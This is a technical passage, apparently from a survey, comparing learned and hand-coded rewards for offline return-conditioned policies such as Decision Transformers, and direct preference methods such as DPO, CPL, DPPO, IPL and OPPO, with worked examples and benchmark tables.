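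To fix this, they tune the targets on the real system. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and use it to try only targets that are very likely to be safe. With a relabeled dataset, each trial run would also need a score. The learned reward is a poor choice for this because a target that exploits the reward model's errors would score high, so it is safer to have people compare the trial runs.

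### When return conditioning works in theory

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) proved a guarantee with two main conditions. The dataset must cover the requested return, and the environment must be nearly deterministic, so that the same action in the same state almost always has the same result.

When rewards depend on chance, a higher target can lead to a lower average return. For example, say a safe action always earns 3, and a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. Every recorded episode with a return of 10 used the risky action, so a policy with a target of 10 always gambles and earns 1 on average. With a target of 3, it takes the safe action and earns 3. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) study this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* and replace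 each episode's return with an average over similar episodes, so that luck cancels out. QDT's rule doesn't help, because it keeps the larger of the recorded return and the estimated value, which leaves a lucky episode's return at 10.

Wachi and colleagues extend the guarantee to rewards that can take any value in a range, which matters here because reward models output such numbers. Rewards in their theorem lie between 0 and 1, and $z$ is the requested pair of total reward and total safety cost. For a policy trained on $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, the achieved pair $J$ satisfies

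$$J \approx z + \frac{H^2}{\sqrt n}\,F(z)$$

apart from a small bias and terms that vanish faster as $n$ grows. $F$ is a random but, under suitable conditions, smooth function of the target. Nearby targets therefore miss by similar amounts, which is why a few trial runs can reveal a better target. Halving this part of the error takes four times as many episodes.

The formula doesn't predict how large the miss will be in practice. With 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, $H^2/\sqrt n$ is about 31,600, while the largest possible return is 1,000, so the bound allows any outcome unless $F$ is tiny.

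A Markovian learned reward automatically meets some of the theorem's assumptions, because it always gives the same state and action the same reward, and the recorded agents can't have reacted to rewards that nobody had computed yet. But the theorem would then apply to the learned return, so a policy could achieve exactly the return the user requested and still behave badly because the reward model was wrong. The theorem also assumes that the policy can keep track of the rewards it has earned, which the equal-share rule doesn't allow.

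Coverage is harder to satisfy for whole trajectories than for single steps. Suppose the best policy always takes one action at each of ten steps, and the recorded agents took that action 80% of the time. At any one step, the best action is 1.25 times as common under the best policy as in the data. For the whole trajectory, the ratio is $1.25^{10} \approx 9.3$, and it grows with length.

Kang and Oh argue that learning from preferences needs this stricter kind of coverage, whatever the policy. Their guarantee assumes it, and they cite a proof by Zhan and colleagues that it is essential. This seems to conflict with Ren and Xie's result, which needs coverage only of states and actions, possibly because Zhan and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, while Ren and Xie assume that the total is the sum of per-step rewards. A plain return-conditioned policy needs good complete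 episodes in either case.

### Do sequence policies suit history-dependent rewards?

In theory, a Decision Transformer should suit history-dependent rewards better than a temporal-difference method. When the same state earns different rewards depending on what came before, a value function that receives only the current state has to average them, but a return-to-go is a sum of rewards and stays correct. Yamagata and colleagues point out, without testing it, that Q-learning assumes the reward depends only on the current state and action, while the Decision Transformer does not. They say that QDT doesn't make this assumption either, although it gets its values from CQL, which does.

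The policy's context window limits this advantage. Tu and colleagues' transformers receive the last 5 or 20 steps, while labelers and reward models usually receive clips of 100 or 200. If a robot dropped a can 50 steps ago, the drop is outside the policy's context, so the policy encounters identical situations whose returns differ as if by luck.

The closest thing to a test with temporal-difference policies suggests the opposite. When Kim and colleagues gave IQL the previous step's predicted reward, its average scores with Preference Transformer fell. With rewards from an LSTM, its average fell from 24.3 to 20.0 on AntMaze and from 71.0 to 51.9 on locomotion. On one dataset, hopper medium-expert, the score with Preference Transformer rose instead, from 69.0 to 79.8.

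This is weak evidence about sequence policies. A single number can't encode whether the robot dropped a can or how often a hopper has rotated, and IQL's settings may also have contributed to the poor result. A Decision Transformer receives the actual states and actions, and it trains without value estimates, which the extra input may have disturbed in IQL.

The closest direct evidence is the comparison in which Preference Transformer rewards did worse than Markovian ones, apparently with DTR as the policy. The way Tu and colleagues cut long episodes into blocks before relabeling may have caused this. Like IQL's Q-function, DTR's takes only the current state and action, so DTR has the same weakness.

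No published experiment seems to have trained a plain Decision Transformer on both Markovian and history-dependent rewards learned from the same labels. The hopper's double backflip would be a good task for this comparison because its reward depends on history, and a policy trained on complete backflips would not have to stitch trajectories together. The experiment would train a Decision Transformer and IQL on each kind of reward, with a context window long enough to cover the whole jump. If sequence policies are better suited to history-dependent rewards, switching from Markovian to history-dependent rewards should help the Decision Transformer more than IQL.

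## Compared with hand-coded rewards

On benchmarks that come with a hand-coded reward, policies trained on learned rewards usually score slightly lower than policies trained on the hand-coded one. But D4RL scores every policy with the hand-coded reward, which gives policies trained on that reward an advantage.

### What the score leaves out

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for HalfCheetah as

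$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance moved forward during a step, $\Delta t$ is the step's duration and $\tau$ is the motor torque. Nothing in the formula concerns posture. Suppose one policy runs on its hind legs at 5.2 meters per second and another runs on all fours at 5.0, with equal torque. The upright runner earns 200 more points over 1,000 steps, even if every labeler prefers the normal gait.

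Tu and colleagues suggest that their hybrid policy, DTR, may trail some other methods on HalfCheetah because the hand-coded reward favors behavior that people don't want, such as running on two legs. Another possible reason they give is that transformers are poor at stitching trajectories together. They test neither explanation, but training the same policy on the hand-coded reward would help separate them. If it still trailed, the labelers' preferences couldn't be the whole reason. The gap is also small, since DTR is at most 4 points behind the best method on any of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

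In a more direct test, people would compare a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the hand-coded reward. The blind test by Kim and colleagues came close, but it compared only policies trained on learned rewards, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer those policies to ones trained on the benchmark's hand-coded reward.

### Training with no reward at all

High scores are also weak evidence for a learned reward when a policy can get them without any reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took 17 D4RL datasets and replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. Neither replacement distinguishes good steps from bad ones. They trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and averaged the results of three runs per dataset.

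On the hopper's medium dataset, the policy earned a return of 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the constant average. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the returns were 4,138 and 3,935. Only five of the 17 datasets met the researchers' threshold, a loss of about 20% of the gap between the true-reward policy and the worst alternative. These were two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a kitchen task and HalfCheetah data from random behavior. (An earlier version, Shin and Brown (2021), *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, set the threshold at 25% and selected the same five, so the exact cutoff mattered little.)

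AWR's formula partly explains this. AWR copies recorded actions and weights each by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, every $A$ is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behavior cloning, which works well when most of the recorded behavior is good.

Some of the apparent insensitivity to the reward arises because the policy does badly with every reward, which makes comparing them uninformative. AWR evidently failed on HalfCheetah's expert data, where it earned only 468 with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on the medium data.

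Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from a scripted teacher's comparisons, using their OPRL method to choose the pairs. The table puts both sets of results on one scale, where a random policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The constant-reward figures were converted from the published returns.

| Dataset | Better of the two constant rewards | Learned reward |
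|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 12.8 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | −11.5 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80.0 | 113.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97.5 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 103.6 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 108.0 | 98.4 |

In the mazes, the learned reward accounts for almost all of the policy's success. On hopper medium-replay, a constant reward did better than the learned reward, so the learned reward's score of 98.4% of the true reward's performance is not evidence that it helped. With three runs per dataset, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but the difference between the mazes and the locomotion tasks is far too large for that.

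### The survival instinct

Behavior cloning can't be the whole explanation, because some policies trained on wrong rewards do much better than cloning. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies using five algorithms, including IQL and the Decision Transformer, on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 simulated robot-arm tasks. They tried the true reward, zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the negated true reward.

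On the hopper's medium dataset, a cloned policy stayed upright for an average of 541 steps out of 1,000. ATAC, a temporal-difference method with strong built-in pessimism, lasted 808 steps with the true reward and 998 with the reversed reward, even though the latter penalizes staying upright and moving forward.

Li and colleagues call the cause a survival instinct. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to situations that the dataset doesn't contain, so its policy tries to remain in familiar situations for as long as possible. In effect, it solves a constrained problem:

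$$\max_\pi\ V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded data}$$

where $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the total that policy $\pi$ earns under the wrong reward $\tilde r$. If every way of staying within the data is also a good way of doing the task, the wrong reward does little harm.

In the hopper data, recording stops when the robot falls, so long episodes are good ones. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. In the medium dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so length can't distinguish good episodes from bad ones, and policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning. The medium-replay datasets for the hopper and walker contain many different ways of staying upright, and the true reward generally helped there too.

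To express how far a dataset can replace its reward, they propose

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\ 0\right)}$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true return obtained with the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst policy still gets 80, the estimate is 5. If the worst policy gets nothing, it is 1. With ATAC, it was infinite for the hopper and walker expert datasets.

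Two choices in the experiment probably made wrong rewards look better than they would in practice. For the hopper and walker, Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the data used with wrong rewards, so that a fall would take the agent outside the data. They also tuned each temporal-difference method's settings separately for each dataset and reward using the true score, which would be unavailable to someone without a true reward.

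### Does a Decision Transformer use its reward?

The Decision Transformer has no pessimism to create a survival instinct. Yet Li and colleagues, who did not tune its settings, describe it as mostly insensitive to the reward on datasets with a strong length bias, and almost equally successful with every reward on the robot-arm tasks. They suggest this is because it doesn't explicitly maximize returns. The table shows how many steps its policies stayed upright.

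| Dataset | Cloning | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Reversed rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 541 | 641 | 639 | 633 | 630 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 345 | 742 | 836 | 826 | 935 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 542 | 814 | 818 | 852 | 817 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 313 | 756 | 842 | 741 | 776 |

The true reward produced the longest episodes only on hopper medium-replay, and even there about two thirds of the improvement over cloning remained when all rewards were zero. A Decision Transformer with zero rewards is a kind of cloning, but it receives the last 20 steps and uses a different network. Comparing a Decision Transformer with a simpler cloned policy can therefore exaggerate the reward's contribution. The same transformer with zero rewards is a better baseline.

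Episode length is only part of the score, and a policy can stay upright without running fast. There were also exceptions, such as hopper data from random behavior, where the Decision Transformer lasted 245 steps with true rewards and 103 with random ones.

The reversed-reward result is odd, because a high target under a reversed reward should make the robot fall quickly. The way the target changes during a run may explain it. Suppose a recorded hopper falls after 20 steps with a true reward of 1 per step. Its reversed return is −20, among the highest in the dataset. The program sets the target to −20 and subtracts −1 after every step, so the target rises to 0 by step 20. If the robot is still upright at step 50, the target is 30, which no recorded episode contains. The network must then extrapolate and may continue hopping normally. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

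Random rewards may instead help because they give longer episodes higher returns. When rewards average 0.5, a 400-step episode has a return of about 200 and an 800-step episode about 400, so conditioning on a high return favors long episodes. On the hopper, a long episode tends to be a good one. Almost any learned reward that can't be negative would have the same effect, even if the reward model had learned nothing about hopping. On HalfCheetah, random rewards give every episode a return of about 500, with a standard deviation of 9, and rank the episodes purely by chance.

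Li and colleagues warn that relabeling a dataset with a different reward may not remove an unwanted bias, such as a social prejudice. For a return-conditioned policy, this is because the reward can change which recorded behavior the policy copies, but it can't supply better behavior that is missing from the dataset.

### What it takes to "match" the true reward

These findings weaken several claims that learned rewards perform about as well as true ones. Tu and colleagues report that DTR performs comparably with learned and true rewards, averaged over nine locomotion datasets. The early Decision Transformer baseline by Kang and colleagues also came within 5% of true-reward performance on nine such datasets. Neither comparison includes a zero-reward policy, so they don't show how much of the performance depended on any reward.

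A more informative measure is the share of the reward's contribution that the learned reward recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{zero}}{\text{true} - \text{zero}}$$

Suppose a policy scores 84 with the true reward, 82 with a learned reward and 76 with all rewards set to zero. The learned reward reaches 98% of the true reward's score but recovers only 75% of the improvement over zero rewards (6 of 8 points). If the true reward adds almost nothing, the second percentage has a denominator near zero, and the dataset can't be used to judge reward models.

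Some later researchers have responded to the problem. Kang and Oh chose robot-arm datasets on which constant or random rewards lead to failure, and Yang, Hu and colleagues reported zero-reward scores next to their own. Kim and colleagues' maze results are also harder to dismiss, because different learned rewards led to very different scores on the same data, which shows that the policies were sensitive to the reward. The weaker rewards may still have been no better than none, since a bad reward can do worse than zeros.

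Without further training, a person can test whether a trained Decision Transformer responds to reward by requesting a low return in some runs and a high return in others, then watching both. If the behavior looks the same, the policy does not depend on the reward, and improving the reward model won't help.

### The double backflip

Benchmark tasks already have a reward, but the case for learning one is strongest when nobody has a satisfactory formula. Kim and colleagues' double backflip is an example. They trained the hopper online, in four steps:

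1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent explored using a reward for varied experience.
2. The researchers answered 100 comparisons of what it had done.
3. They trained Preference Transformer on the answers and used it to relabel all the agent's stored experience.
4. The agent practiced for another 10,000 steps, and the cycle repeated.

Three rounds, or 300 comparisons, were enough for an agent to learn a double backflip. The paper also includes a video of a triple backflip. An agent whose learned reward was Markovian, and so couldn't count rotations, failed to learn the double backflip. The paper gives no success rate for either agent.

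They also didn't test a hand-coded reward. One could write a program that adds up the torso's rotation after takeoff and gives a bonus if the hopper lands upright after two full turns. Such a program has a memory, so the failure of the Markovian model isn't evidence against it. But an untrained hopper would almost never get the bonus, so the programmer would need to reward partial progress without making a clumsy half-turn score higher than a proper jump.

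The experiment supports using learned rewards for agents that can keep interacting with their environment. Relabeling an ordinary hopper dataset with the same reward model would not produce a return-conditioned policy that does backflips, because the dataset contains no backflips to imitate.

Shin and colleagues did get new behavior from fixed recordings, but by stitching. Their data showed a point moving between random places in an open maze and never a complete orbit. From comparisons of short clips, their policy learned to circle the maze counterclockwise. In another test, they recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a hinged pole and taught three behaviors:

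| Behavior | Steps out of 200 in the recordings | Steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

These examples show flexibility better than they show that some rewards are hard to write. The researchers counted successful steps by checking the cart's position and the pole's angle or direction of spin, and they could have used the same check as a hand-coded reward. In a pilot study, they asked six people to teach the orbit and a maze goal. All six succeeded with the orbit. In the maze, the best method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. None of these policies was return-conditioned, and a plain Decision Transformer would probably struggle with an orbit that no recorded episode completes.

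### What each kind of reward costs

For simulated tasks, hand-coding a reward takes about as much human time as learning one from comparisons. OpenAI reported in its 2017 post *Learning from Human Preferences* that its researchers took two hours to write a reward for a single backflip. Learning the reward instead took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, and the resulting backflip looked more graceful. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for an expert, the handwritten reward costs $120, compared with about $143 for writing instructions and labeling 500 comparisons at 10 seconds each.

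The bigger drawback of a hand-coded reward is revising it. Each revision requires training a policy to see what the new formula encourages, which takes hours. A learned reward may need revisions too, but people can catch some of its mistakes by checking how it ranks recorded episodes. The same quick check works for hand-coded rewards, and programmers should use it before training a policy.

On a physical robot, measuring what a reward formula needs can take more work than writing the formula or labeling comparisons. If the recordings contain only video, someone must build a system to extract the positions the formula uses, while a labeler can judge the video as it is.

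### How each kind fails

Hand-coded rewards most often fail by leaving something out. The scripted teachers that preferred flipped or falling robots were using hand-coded rewards, so a policy trained directly on those rewards has the same problem. Adding more terms creates a different risk, because terms that look sensible individually can add up to a reward that favors the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it holds a can and 10 points for dropping the can into a bin, which ends the episode. Dropping it after 20 steps gives a return of 30, while holding it for 100 steps and never finishing the task gives a return of 100.

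Booth and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of mistake in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The experts they observed tended to design rewards by weighing individual states and actions, although learning algorithms optimize total reward. They also found that a reward adjusted by trial and error can fit one algorithm and its settings but work poorly with another. A reward tuned for IQL may therefore need checking before it is used to train a Decision Transformer.

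In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Those agents could explore, whereas a return-conditioned policy learns from recorded episodes and is less likely to find a new loophole in the reward. But if a few of those episodes happened to exploit a loophole, a high target return selects them for the policy to imitate.

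Learned rewards fail less predictably than hand-coded ones. Retraining the same model on the same labels can produce a different error, while a faulty formula makes the same error every time and anyone can read the line that causes it. Learned rewards also take longer to repair. A programmer can add a penalty for flipping over to a hand-coded reward in a minute. To correct a learned reward, someone has to find clips of robots flipping over, have people compare them with clips of upright robots, retrain the model and check that nothing else changed.

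| Reward | Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Omits an event such as a flip | Episodes with the event rank near the top |
| Hand-coded | Contains a loophole | High returns, with the task unfinished in the same way in every run |
| Hand-coded | Tuned to one algorithm | Performance drops after a change of algorithm |
| Learned | Random errors in labels | Low held-out accuracy, and small gaps between good and bad clips |
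| Learned | Too few clips of some behavior | Ensemble members disagree about unlabeled episodes of that kind |
| Learned | Overrates some steps | High learned returns for runs that people judge to be poor |

A hand-coded reward has another advantage for return-conditioned policies. If the robot can measure the quantities used to compute the reward during a run, the program can subtract the actual reward from the target return after every step, rather than an approximation.

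### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write the reward formula, which removes much of the programming work. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each one. The system then gave GPT-4 the training statistics of the best candidate and asked for improved versions. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

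That comparison has the same weakness as the D4RL scores, because the system chose among candidates using a handwritten measure of success. It also trained its policies by trial and error in a simulator, so the results are not evidence about return-conditioned policies or fixed datasets. Language models have improved greatly since 2023 and would probably write better first drafts now, but they still have no access to unstated preferences, such as how much speed to give up for a steadier landing.

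Testing candidate reward programs takes far more computing than writing them. If each program takes 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at $15 per million, 20 programs cost 60 cents. But a search with five rounds of 16 candidates requires 80 training runs. If each run takes five hours, as IQL did for Tu and colleagues, the search takes 400 hours on one graphics card.

With a fixed dataset, human comparisons could replace most of those runs. A language model would write 20 reward functions, and a program would test each one on 200 pairs of clips that people had already judged, then select the function that matched the most judgments. At the earlier rates, labeling the pairs costs about $33. The selected function needs a second test on fresh pairs, because the best of 20 functions that are each 80% accurate could score about 85% on the first 200 by luck. This method would use far fewer labels than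 fitting a neural network because it only chooses among 20 candidates, but its weakness is that all 20 might omit the same thing.

### When to use which

A hand-coded reward is the better choice when the goal can be computed from what the recordings already contain, such as whether the can reached the bin or how far the robot is from the exit. It gives every step an exact value, including steps unlike anything a labeler saw. It is also safer when episodes vary greatly in length, because a programmer can decide how much to reward finishing early, which can't be learned from comparisons of equal-length clips. A language model can write the first version of the reward, but a person should still watch the episodes that the reward ranks highest and lowest.

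Learning the reward makes more sense when people can recognize good behavior but can't define it using the recorded measurements. Examples include a natural gait, careful handling of an object and any task recorded only on video. The dataset should contain both good and bad examples, with enough labels to cover the main ways of succeeding and failing. For a return-conditioned policy, some of the good examples should be complete episodes.

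If nearly all the trajectories are good, the transformer may not need either the learned or the hand-coded reward. One extra training run with all rewards set to zero shows whether they help.

Many practical tasks have both a clear outcome and a matter of style. In that case, the two kinds of reward can be added together:

$$r_t = w\, r_t^{\text{code}} + \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r_t^{\text{code}}$ is the hand-coded part, such as a bonus for reaching the bin, and $\hat r$ is the learned part. Fitting the weight $w$ and the network together on the same comparisons puts both parts on one scale. This works only if labelers must choose between outcome and style in some pairs, for example between a clumsy success and a graceful miss. Otherwise, the labels don't indicate how much style people would give up for a success, so someone has to set $w$ by hand.

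## Compared with training the policy directly on preferences

Relabeling stores a learned reward on every step, which causes several of the difficulties described so far. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, Preference Transformer's importance weights are lost when the reward is stored, and the target return has to match the reward's scale. Direct methods store no rewards and instead train the policy to be more likely to act as agents did in the preferred clips than as they did in the rejected ones.

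### The derivation of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), for language models. It is easiest to follow for a single decision, where an agent in state $s$ takes one action $a$, earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and stops. Training should raise the reward without moving the policy $\pi$ too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one that imitates the recorded behavior:

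$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of differing. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(r(s,a)/\beta\right)}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

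$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If a labeler compares two actions in the same state, $\log Z(s)$ is the same for both and cancels. With $a^+$ for the preferred action and $a^-$ for the other, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

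where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Only the policy has adjustable numbers in this formula, so no separate reward model is necessary.

Suppose the reference policy turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, $\beta$ is 1, and turning right earns 2 more reward than turning left. The best policy multiplies the odds of a right turn by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which raises the probability of turning right to 65%. We can also recover the reward difference from the two policies. The log-ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference policy's is 1.18 for right and −0.82 for left, and subtracting these gives 2.

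### What is lost in control tasks

A clip of a robot contains many decisions, and each one changes the situation the robot faces next. The log-ratio then no longer equals the reward plus a constant. It equals the advantage, which is the value of taking an action minus the value of the state. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total that the best policy can expect from state $s$, including the penalty for departing from the reference. Leaving out discounting and chance, the rewards along a segment of $H$ steps add up to

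$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_{H+1})$$

The two values at the end drop out for text but usually remain for control. When a language model writes two answers to one question, both start from the same state, so $V^*(s_1)$ cancels, and the last value is zero because nothing follows a finished answer. Two robot clips usually start in different states and stop midway. Their values depend on how the environment responds to actions, and the DPO loss contains no information about those responses. If the environment is partly random, the summed reward also includes a luck term, which the policy's probabilities can't account for.

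A temporal-difference method trained on relabeled data learns these values explicitly. A Decision Transformer doesn't, but its returns-to-go reflect what happened after each step in the recorded trajectory. A direct method for control must get this information elsewhere or make an assumption that removes the need for it.

### Judging clips by regret

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), assumes that people judge a segment by its regret instead of its summed reward. Regret measures how far the segment departs from optimal decisions. Knox and colleagues had proposed this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

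Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of −1 per step and starts five steps from the exit. One clip shows a robot taking two steps toward the exit, and another shows a robot taking two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will pick each one equally often. But the first robot can still finish with the best possible total of −5, while the second can do no better than −9. Their regrets are 0 and 4, and most people would pick the first clip.

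A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, apart from discounting, and the advantages are exactly what the log-ratios measure. The start and end values therefore drop out, and the preference probability depends on the policy alone:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \alpha \log \pi(a_t^1 \mid s_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \alpha \log \pi(a_t^1 \mid s_t^1)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \alpha \log \pi(a_t^0 \mid s_t^0)\right)}$$

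Here $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. This version has no reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the version that divides each probability by the reference policy's. Training either version is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of clips.

Some evidence supports this assumption. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real human preferences better than summed reward, and that rewards learned under the regret model led to policies that better matched people's preferences. Regret is also consistent with the cases in which people overruled a scripted teacher, because a robot that is falling as the clip ends has lost the reward it could have earned afterward.

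Still, to judge strictly by regret, labelers would need to know the best possible outcome from every state. Someone who has never controlled a hopper can't easily tell whether a stumble was avoidable. Kim and colleagues also told labelers to reject an ant that had fallen over, which doesn't match the theory perfectly. If the ant fell before the clip began, its actions during the clip might have little regret.

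If people do judge by regret, an ordinary reward model fits advantages, which are then used as if they were rewards. This may harm a return-conditioned policy less than it seems, because the return-to-go would become minus the regret still to come. In a deterministic environment, that ranks episodes from the same starting state in the same order as their true returns. The best possible target would also be zero from every state, although comparisons of equal-length clips still wouldn't be enough to work out where zero is. Nobody seems to have tested this, and tests with a scripted teacher that sums rewards couldn't show it.

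### Distances, Q-values and preference vectors

Direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), from An and colleagues (2023), compares actions instead of probabilities. In outline, it measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one at each step of a clip, averages this into a distance $d$, and sets

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(-d(\pi, \sigma^1)\right)}{\exp\left(-d(\pi, \sigma^1)\right) + \exp\left(-d(\pi, \sigma^0)\right)}$$

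DPPO is closely related to CPL, but it compares clips by their distance from the policy's actions. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to its actions, the log-probability of an action is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the policy's mean action. If the policy is 0.2 from the preferred clip and 0.7 from the other, the preference has a probability of about 0.62, and the policy is trained to widen the gap. DPPO doesn't need a reward for each step, but it still depends on a learned model of the labeler, a second network that predicts which of two clips the labeler would choose and is used to label more pairs.

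Inverse preference learning (IPL), from Hejna and Sadigh, keeps a Q-function and calculates the reward from it:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

If an action is worth 10, the next state is worth 8 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is $10 - 0.99 \times 8 = 2.08$. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the Q-function on the comparisons. The implied reward depends on the next state, so IPL accounts for the environment's dynamics, which DPO does not. But as a temporal-difference method, it may stitch together paths and overestimate their value. It is also only partly an alternative to relabeling, because one could write its implied rewards into the dataset.

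The method closest to a Decision Transformer is offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), which Kang and colleagues proposed in the paper that also contains the early relabeling baseline. OPPO replaces the requested return with a learned vector:

1. An encoder compresses a whole trajectory into a vector $z$.
2. A GPT-style policy receives $z$ where a Decision Transformer would receive a return-to-go, and learns to reproduce the trajectory.
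3. The comparisons train both the encoder and one extra vector, $z^*$, which stands for ideal behavior.
4. When the policy runs, it always receives $z^*$.

For the third step, let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the vectors of the preferred and rejected trajectories. The loss is

$$\max\left(\lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m,\ 0\right)$$

with a margin $m$. If $z^*$ is 3 away from the preferred trajectory and 2 away from the rejected one, and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. It reaches zero once the preferred trajectory is closer by at least 1.

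OPPO needs no target return, so no rewards have to be subtracted from one during a run. Kang and colleagues also argue that a single number per step is an information bottleneck, especially when the goal depends on history. For example, a vector that describes the whole trajectory could include how many times a hopper has rotated.

OPPO's policy responds to the vector it is given. Its total score over nine locomotion datasets was 717.7 with $z^*$, 581.9 with the vector of the best recorded trajectory, and 448.9 with that of the worst. Using preferences to train only $z^*$, and not the encoder, lowered the total over the three medium-replay datasets from 200.4 to 184.2.

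| Method | Score for a clip | Value function | Role of unlabeled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Log-probability of its actions | No | None in the preference loss |
| DPPO | Closeness of its actions to the policy's | No | Source of extra pairs for a predictor to label |
| IPL | Sum of rewards implied by a Q-function | Yes | Can help train the Q-function and policy |
| OPPO | Closeness of its vector to $z^*$ | No | Train the encoder and the policy |

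### Locomotion results

Tu and colleagues compared DPPO with a Decision Transformer trained on relabeled data and with DTR, their hybrid of a Decision Transformer and a Q-function. These are average normalized scores over the hopper, the walker and HalfCheetah:

| Policy | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 37.0 | 55.0 | 102.8 | 64.9 |
| Relabeled Decision Transformer | 54.6 | 51.9 | 96.0 | 67.5 |
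| DTR | 73.6 | 71.3 | 103.7 | 82.9 |

The overall averages favor relabeling, but the DPPO row combines results from two sources. An and colleagues ran the medium-replay and medium-expert experiments, where DPPO beats the relabeled Decision Transformer by about 5 points on average across six datasets. Tu and colleagues ran the medium experiments themselves, and there DPPO trails by almost 18 points. It also does much worse on those three datasets than plain cloning, which copies all the data and averages 61.4 according to the scores Kang and colleagues list. DPPO may have had poor settings in those runs, so its overall average is weak evidence against direct methods.

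The labels probably differ too. An and colleagues published their results in 2023, before Yuan and colleagues released the crowd labels that the other two policies used. DTR's lead on medium-replay data is large enough to hold despite these objections, but DTR also has a Q-function, and its settings were tuned with the true score.

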